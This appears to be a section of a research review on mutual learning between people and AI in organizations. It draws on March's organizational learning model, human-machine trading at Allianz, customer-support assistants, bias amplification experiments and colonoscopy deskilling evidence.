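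Other contributors give different reasons for keeping people involved. Mari Sako argues that strategists first have to decide what problem they are solving, and that AI's faster search doesn't do this for them. Karim Lakhani, a co-author of the Procter & Gamble experiment, replies to the sceptics that the fair comparison is with fallible human experts, not perfect reasoners. He proposes tournaments in which people alone, people with AI and eventually AI alone would work on the same strategic problems, which would supply the AI-only comparison his experiment lacked.

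Malone has become more cautious about where combining people and AI helps. In 2024 he and his co-authors wrote that the average loss did not make combining them a bad idea, and urged researchers to look for better ways to do it. By October 2026 they were presenting AutoAnalysis as a guide to when to rely on people, when to delegate to AI and how to combine the two. The newer position is that replacing people is sometimes right, which the 2020 advice to businesses did not allow for, and it fits the evidence better.

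## Whether people and machines keep learning from each other

The broad claim is that organizations improve fastest when people and AI systems learn from each other over many rounds. The organization theorist James March modelled mutual learning in 1991, and his model gives reason to doubt that the fastest learners end up knowing the most. Later researchers added machines to his model or studied AI in call centres, trading rooms and clinics. Neither they nor March were testing Malone's proposal, but their work bears on parts of the broad claim.

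### March's model

In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, March (1991) considers an organization that teaches its members a set of shared beliefs while also adopting beliefs from them. He calls the shared beliefs the organizational code. In a company, they would be its procedures, rules and norms.

Reality in the model is a list of *m* facts, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. Each of *n* people holds a belief about every fact, which can be 1, −1 or 0 (no opinion). People start with random beliefs, and the code starts at 0 on everything. Two things then happen in every period:

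- People learn from the code. Where the code has an opinion and a person's belief differs from it, the person adopts the code's with probability *p*₁.
- The code learns from the people who are right about more facts than it is. If most of them disagree with it on some fact, it keeps its old belief with probability (1 − *p*₂)^*k*, where *k* is the number who disagree minus the number who don't.

*p*₁ is how readily people conform, and *p*₂ is how readily the organization learns from its best-informed members. With *p*₂ at 0.5 and *k* at 3, the code's belief would change 87.5% of the time.

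Nobody in March's model observes reality directly. Knowledge improves only because the code, the organization's shared set of beliefs, copies people who are right more often than the code is. People in turn copy the code, including its errors. March simulated 50 people and 30 facts, with 80 runs for each setting. The people and the code eventually agreed on everything, and learning then stopped, even if some of their shared beliefs were wrong.

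Final knowledge was highest when the code learned quickly from people who conformed slowly, because the code can learn only from people who disagree with it. Suppose someone holds a correct belief and the code holds the opposite one. If *p*₁ is 0.1, the person has a 59% chance of still holding that belief five periods later. If *p*₁ is 0.9, the chance is 1 in 100,000, so the belief will probably disappear before the code can learn it.

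The learning loop that improves fastest at first may not end up best. The code is usually closer to the truth than the average member, so people who conform to it quickly also gain knowledge quickly, but the organization then settles at a lower level of knowledge. A company that compared two loops after only a few rounds could easily pick the one that ends up worse.

March found that, for the same average learning rate (*p*₁), an organization with some fast and some slow learners ended up knowing more than one where everyone learned at the same rate. Before everyone agreed, most of the gains from this variety came from the slow learners and went to the fast ones, so nobody has much reason to learn slowly.

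Agreement is more dangerous when the world changes. March gave each fact a 2% chance of flipping each period. With fixed membership, the code's knowledge rose for a while and then decayed to the level of chance, because people who all agreed had nothing new to teach it. Giving each person a 10% chance of being replaced each period prevented the decay. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but they helped because their beliefs were different.

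In Malone's loop, the program has roughly the same role as the code in March's model. It learns from the experts, and they may learn from its suggestions. But March's code learns only from people who are closer to the truth than it is, while the program at Procter & Gamble learns from the panel's verdicts whether or not they are right. Malone's separate idea of tracking who foresees breakthroughs would be closer to March's model, if a company could collect enough results.

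A second model in the same article concerns competition. The more rivals a company has, the more its chance of finishing first depends on how much its results vary, and the less it depends on their average. March thought that computer-based analysis would often improve the reliability of decisions faster than their quality. A strategy machine that did this would help a company avoid last place but might lower its chance of finishing first.

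### Adding machine learners

Sturm, Gerlach and colleagues, in a 2021 article in MIS Quarterly, used agent-based simulations, in which many simulated individuals follow simple rules, to study organizations with both human and machine learners. Sturm (2023) summarizes the results in *Exploring Human and Artificial Intelligence Collaboration and Its Impact on Organizational Performance*. The simulations varied how well the machines could learn when the organization first set them up, how heavily people reconfigured them afterwards, and whether people explored new ideas or exploited what the organization already believed.

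Machines that could learn well from the start reduced the need for people to explore. This eases March's conflict, because people can conform sooner if machines are finding new ideas. But the machines presumably have to learn about the world, since a program trained only on a panel's verdicts would not add much variety to the panel.

The effect of people reconfiguring the machines depended on how good the machines were at the start and how much people explored. If the machines started out weak, more reconfiguration helped the organization, with diminishing returns when people mostly exploited existing beliefs and increasing returns when they explored. If the machines started out strong and people explored, a moderate amount was best, and heavy reconfiguration reduced what the organization learned. This is plausibly because people who explore hold many wrong beliefs and can overwrite correct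 information in the machines.

In a changing environment, organizations learned well with machines only if people kept exploring and the organization quickly recorded what its most knowledgeable people believed. Strong machines helped more as the environment became more turbulent, and they reduced the need for drastic measures such as forcing staff to leave.

Sturm concludes that organizations should never take people completely out of the loop, even when they have automated most of a task. This conflicts with Malone's example, which ends in a handover. "Never" is a strong conclusion to draw from a simulation, which can only show what follows from its own rules. But the result does suggest that a handover has a drawback that counting agreements would not reveal.

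### Traders who learned from a machine, and the reverse

The clearest field case of learning in both directions comes from Allianz Global Investors, an asset manager that set up a machine-learning system to trade futures alongside its human traders. Sturm, Koppe and colleagues (2021) analysed its records from December 2020 to April 2021 in *The Case of Human-Machine Trading as Bilateral Organizational Learning*.

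For each order, a trader or the system chooses an execution algorithm supplied by a broker, and the firm compares the resulting price with a market benchmark. Traders could use more than 190 algorithms. They let the system use 22 and chose the four market variables it received. By the time of the study, the system had learned from about 5,500 of its own trades and 1,000 of the traders'. For the first 56 business days, it gave the traders no advice. For the next 40, a pop-up window showed them its forecast of each algorithm's performance on the current order.

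The traders' choices matched the system's in 5.3% of trades before the advice began and 34.0% afterwards. When the researchers retrained the system on the traders' choices, it replaced the algorithm it had recommended most for simple orders with another and began to recommend two more. Traders followed the advice less on difficult, rare orders, where they were still trying things out. Sturm thinks the variety in their choices was useful because it gave the system data that its own narrower choices would not have produced.

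The combined performance of the traders and the system rose by a small but statistically significant amount. The published ranks imply that a random trade from the advice period would beat a random earlier one about 52.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Small gains matter to a firm whose system alone trades about €10 billion a month. But every trader got the advice at once, so there was no comparison group, and a change in the markets could have produced the same gain. Forty days is also too short to show whether the gain lasted.

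Both sides in this case had prices to learn from, whereas a strategy panel gets no comparable score for the proposals it rejects.

### Customer-service agents during an outage

There is much better evidence that people learn from a machine. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that sells business software. An assistant built on GPT-3 suggested replies during chats, and agents could use, edit or ignore them. The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare agents who already had it with agents who didn't have it yet.

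Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled did not become significantly more productive and the quality of their work fell slightly. New agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a level that those without it took eight to ten months to reach.

These gains could mean that agents had learned or that they were relying on the tool. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used technical failures to tell the two apart. The assistant occasionally went down for a few minutes to a few hours, and agents had to work without it. During these outages, agents who had already used it still finished chats roughly 15% to 25% faster than before they got it. The advantage was small if the outage came one month after an agent got the assistant, and larger after three months. Agents who had followed the suggestions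 closely from the start kept the benefit, while those who had often ignored them showed none.

This is good evidence of durable learning, but it has limits. Outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy, and the customers who wrote in during them may have had different problems than usual. The researchers could measure how long each chat took during an outage but not whether the agent solved the problem. The outages also lasted only a few hours, so they provide little evidence about how skilled agents would be after a few months without the tool.

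The machine's side of the learning is less encouraging. The assistant's developer trained it on past conversations labelled with results, such as whether the agent had solved the problem, and gave extra weight to conversations handled by top performers. So the assistant was largely passing on what the best agents already knew. Those agents then began to follow its suggestions more, even though the quality of their own work slipped slightly. If they stop writing original replies, later versions of the assistant will have less to learn from. Meanwhile, the less skilled agents began to write more like the skilled ones. This is close to March's problem, in which the people who could teach the code come to agree with it.

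Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of such a decline during their study. Agents who got later versions of the assistant gained about as much in their first month as agents who got earlier ones. So the study also does not show the round-to-round improvement in the assistant that the broad claim would require.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a newer paper on a field experiment at Alibaba, raises a similar question over a much shorter period. Customer-service agents had an AI assistant mainly for the first stage of a chat, when they identify the problem and propose a solution. In the later stages, when they no longer had the assistant, they were also faster and took a larger part in the conversation. They may have learned something, but a good diagnosis at the start also makes a chat easier to finish.

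Knowledge lasts in an organization only if it survives changes of staff. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) studies this with chains of participants in which each generation learns from the one before. In the accompanying simulation, three machines join the first generation of some populations and none join later. Later generations solve two tasks alone and then four with help from the previous generation. In the experiment, people could preserve a machine's strategy after the machine had gone, but the machines did not learn from people.

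Machines can also use what they learn from one person to help the next. Communications of the ACM's *Putting Humans Continually in the AI Loop* describes software that adjusts mid-air typing in virtual reality to each user. It starts from what suited earlier users, so later ones spend less time on calibration. Its developers periodically retrain it on early examples to guard against "catastrophic forgetting", in which a system loses old skills as it learns new ones. They have tested it on only one task.

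### Surveys of whole organizations

The broad claim is about organizations, and the best-known organizational evidence is a 2020 survey report from MIT Sloan Management Review and the consulting firm BCG, *Expanding AI's Impact With Organizational Learning*. In it, Ransbotham says that people and machines must "learn from each other" over time to succeed with AI. According to a passage that Low (2021) reprints, only 10% of companies were getting significant financial benefits from AI. The report attributes those companies' success to deliberate changes that helped the organization learn.

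This is very nearly the broad claim, but a survey that finds mutual learning and profit in the same companies cannot show that one produced the other. A company already making money from AI can afford to redesign its processes and train its staff. Good management might also produce both the learning and the profit. Managers who know their AI projects paid off may describe them more generously, including how much everyone learned. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow companies from before they changed their processes, preferably where some changed earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their prospects.

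MIT SMR and BCG's follow-up, *Organizations Combining Organizational Learning and AI-Specific Learning* (2024), has the same weakness. It reports that companies with both kinds of learning are up to 80% more effective at managing uncertainty, but 80% is the maximum, and the figure comes from comparing companies with each other rather than from measuring changes within them.

In an ethnography of AI for hiring, which We Count summarizes, the developers alternated between excluding the recruiters' expertise from the system and including it. Working with the system made both groups reflect on how they produced knowledge. NYU Stern's *Why Most Organizations Aren't Getting Value from Generative AI* describes research by Batia Wiesenfeld and Katherine Kellogg at a healthcare system that adopted generative AI early. They found that the technology could greatly expand how the organization learned,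 although many companies, especially in healthcare, report few organization-wide benefits. Case studies like these can show that mutual learning happens, but a study of one organization can't show that it improved faster than it would have with full automation.

### When both sides learn the wrong thing

Mutual learning can also make both sides worse, as Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot showed in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2025). In one experiment, people judged whether sets of faces were on average more happy or more sad. They leaned slightly toward "sad", choosing it about 53% of the time. An algorithm trained on their answers chose it about 65% of the time. New participants who worked with this algorithm then leaned further toward "sad", even in answers they gave before seeing the algorithm's.

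A program can amplify a slight bias this way without any design fault. If it had no useful information about the faces and 53% of its training answers were "sad", it would make the fewest errors by answering "sad" every time. A program that learns a panel's usual verdict on low prices could likewise turn a mild preference into a firm rule, and experts who read its suggestions might adopt that rule. Blind review would not fully protect against this, because the experts' independent judgments would have changed.

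The experiment covers a little more than one round, since Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the algorithm on the second group's answers. It also does not show how long the shift would last. They found that people who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate, so repetition can spread good judgment as well as bad, depending on what the machine has learned.

### Lost skill and how to keep it

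People may also lose the ability to do the work themselves. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues, gives evidence from four colonoscopy centres in Poland that had introduced software to highlight possible polyps on the screen. The researchers looked only at procedures done without the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after.

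The study compared 1,443 procedures without randomizing them, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. It also doesn't show whether the doctors would have recovered after a few weeks without the software. Still, its result is the opposite of what happened during the outages in customer service. One possible reason is that a support agent who uses a suggested reply sees what to say and how the customer responds, whereas a doctor who waits for a highlighted box gets less practice at searching. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention a similar finding that people who follow GPS directions learn less about an area than people who use a map.

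Regular unaided practice is the obvious remedy, and a plausible one, but it is largely untested. Allianz did something similar when it had its trading system randomly skip a third of the orders it would have taken, which left more for the traders. But the firm did this to balance the work, and people still saw the system's advice on those orders, so it didn't test unaided skill. Neither the colonoscopy study nor the customer-service study included scheduled practice. Such practice also has the same incentive problem as March's slow learners, because the person who practises unaided loses time now, while the organization gets most of the benefit later.

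In March's simulations, moderate turnover kept knowledge from decaying, which supports rotating people through the work. But turnover helped because the organization's code had not shaped the newcomers' beliefs. March notes that recruits who already resembled the organization would be much less useful. A company that rotated its own managers through a review panel might keep more people in practice without gaining much variety. Outsiders would add more variety but make more mistakes at first.

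The best-supported remedy is to bring in results from outside the loop. The traders had market prices and the support assistant had records of which problems agents had solved, and the people in both cases appear to have improved. In the face experiment, people's bias grew when the algorithm learned only from their opinions. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ in many other ways, but it agrees with March's model, where the code improves only because it learns from people who are closer to the truth. This gives Procter & Gamble another reason to pay for trials of some rejected strategies.
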